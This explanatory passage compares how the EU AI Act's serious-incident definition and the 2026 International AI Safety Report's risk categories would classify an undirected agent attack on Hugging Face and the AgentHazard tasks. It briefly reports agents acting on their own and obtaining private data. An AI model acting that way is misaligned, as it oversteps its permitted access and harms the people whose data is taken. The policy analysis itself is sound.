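The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not require a choice between these descriptions. It covers "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", but it hardly needs to, because "incident" covers the remaining cases and the outcome determines whether an event qualifies. This is the yardstick of harm, and "indirectly" is broad enough to include a blocked fire engine.

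The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliability and loss of control, so a system can malfunction in this sense while behaving exactly as its training shaped it to. The Hugging Face attack would count as a malfunction because no person directed it, while the tasks in AgentHazard would count as malicious use, even though the agent's actions might look much the same.

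Under the EU definition, the attack would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed outcomes, perhaps through the private data the agents obtained. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have applied to the internal research model behind most of the activity.
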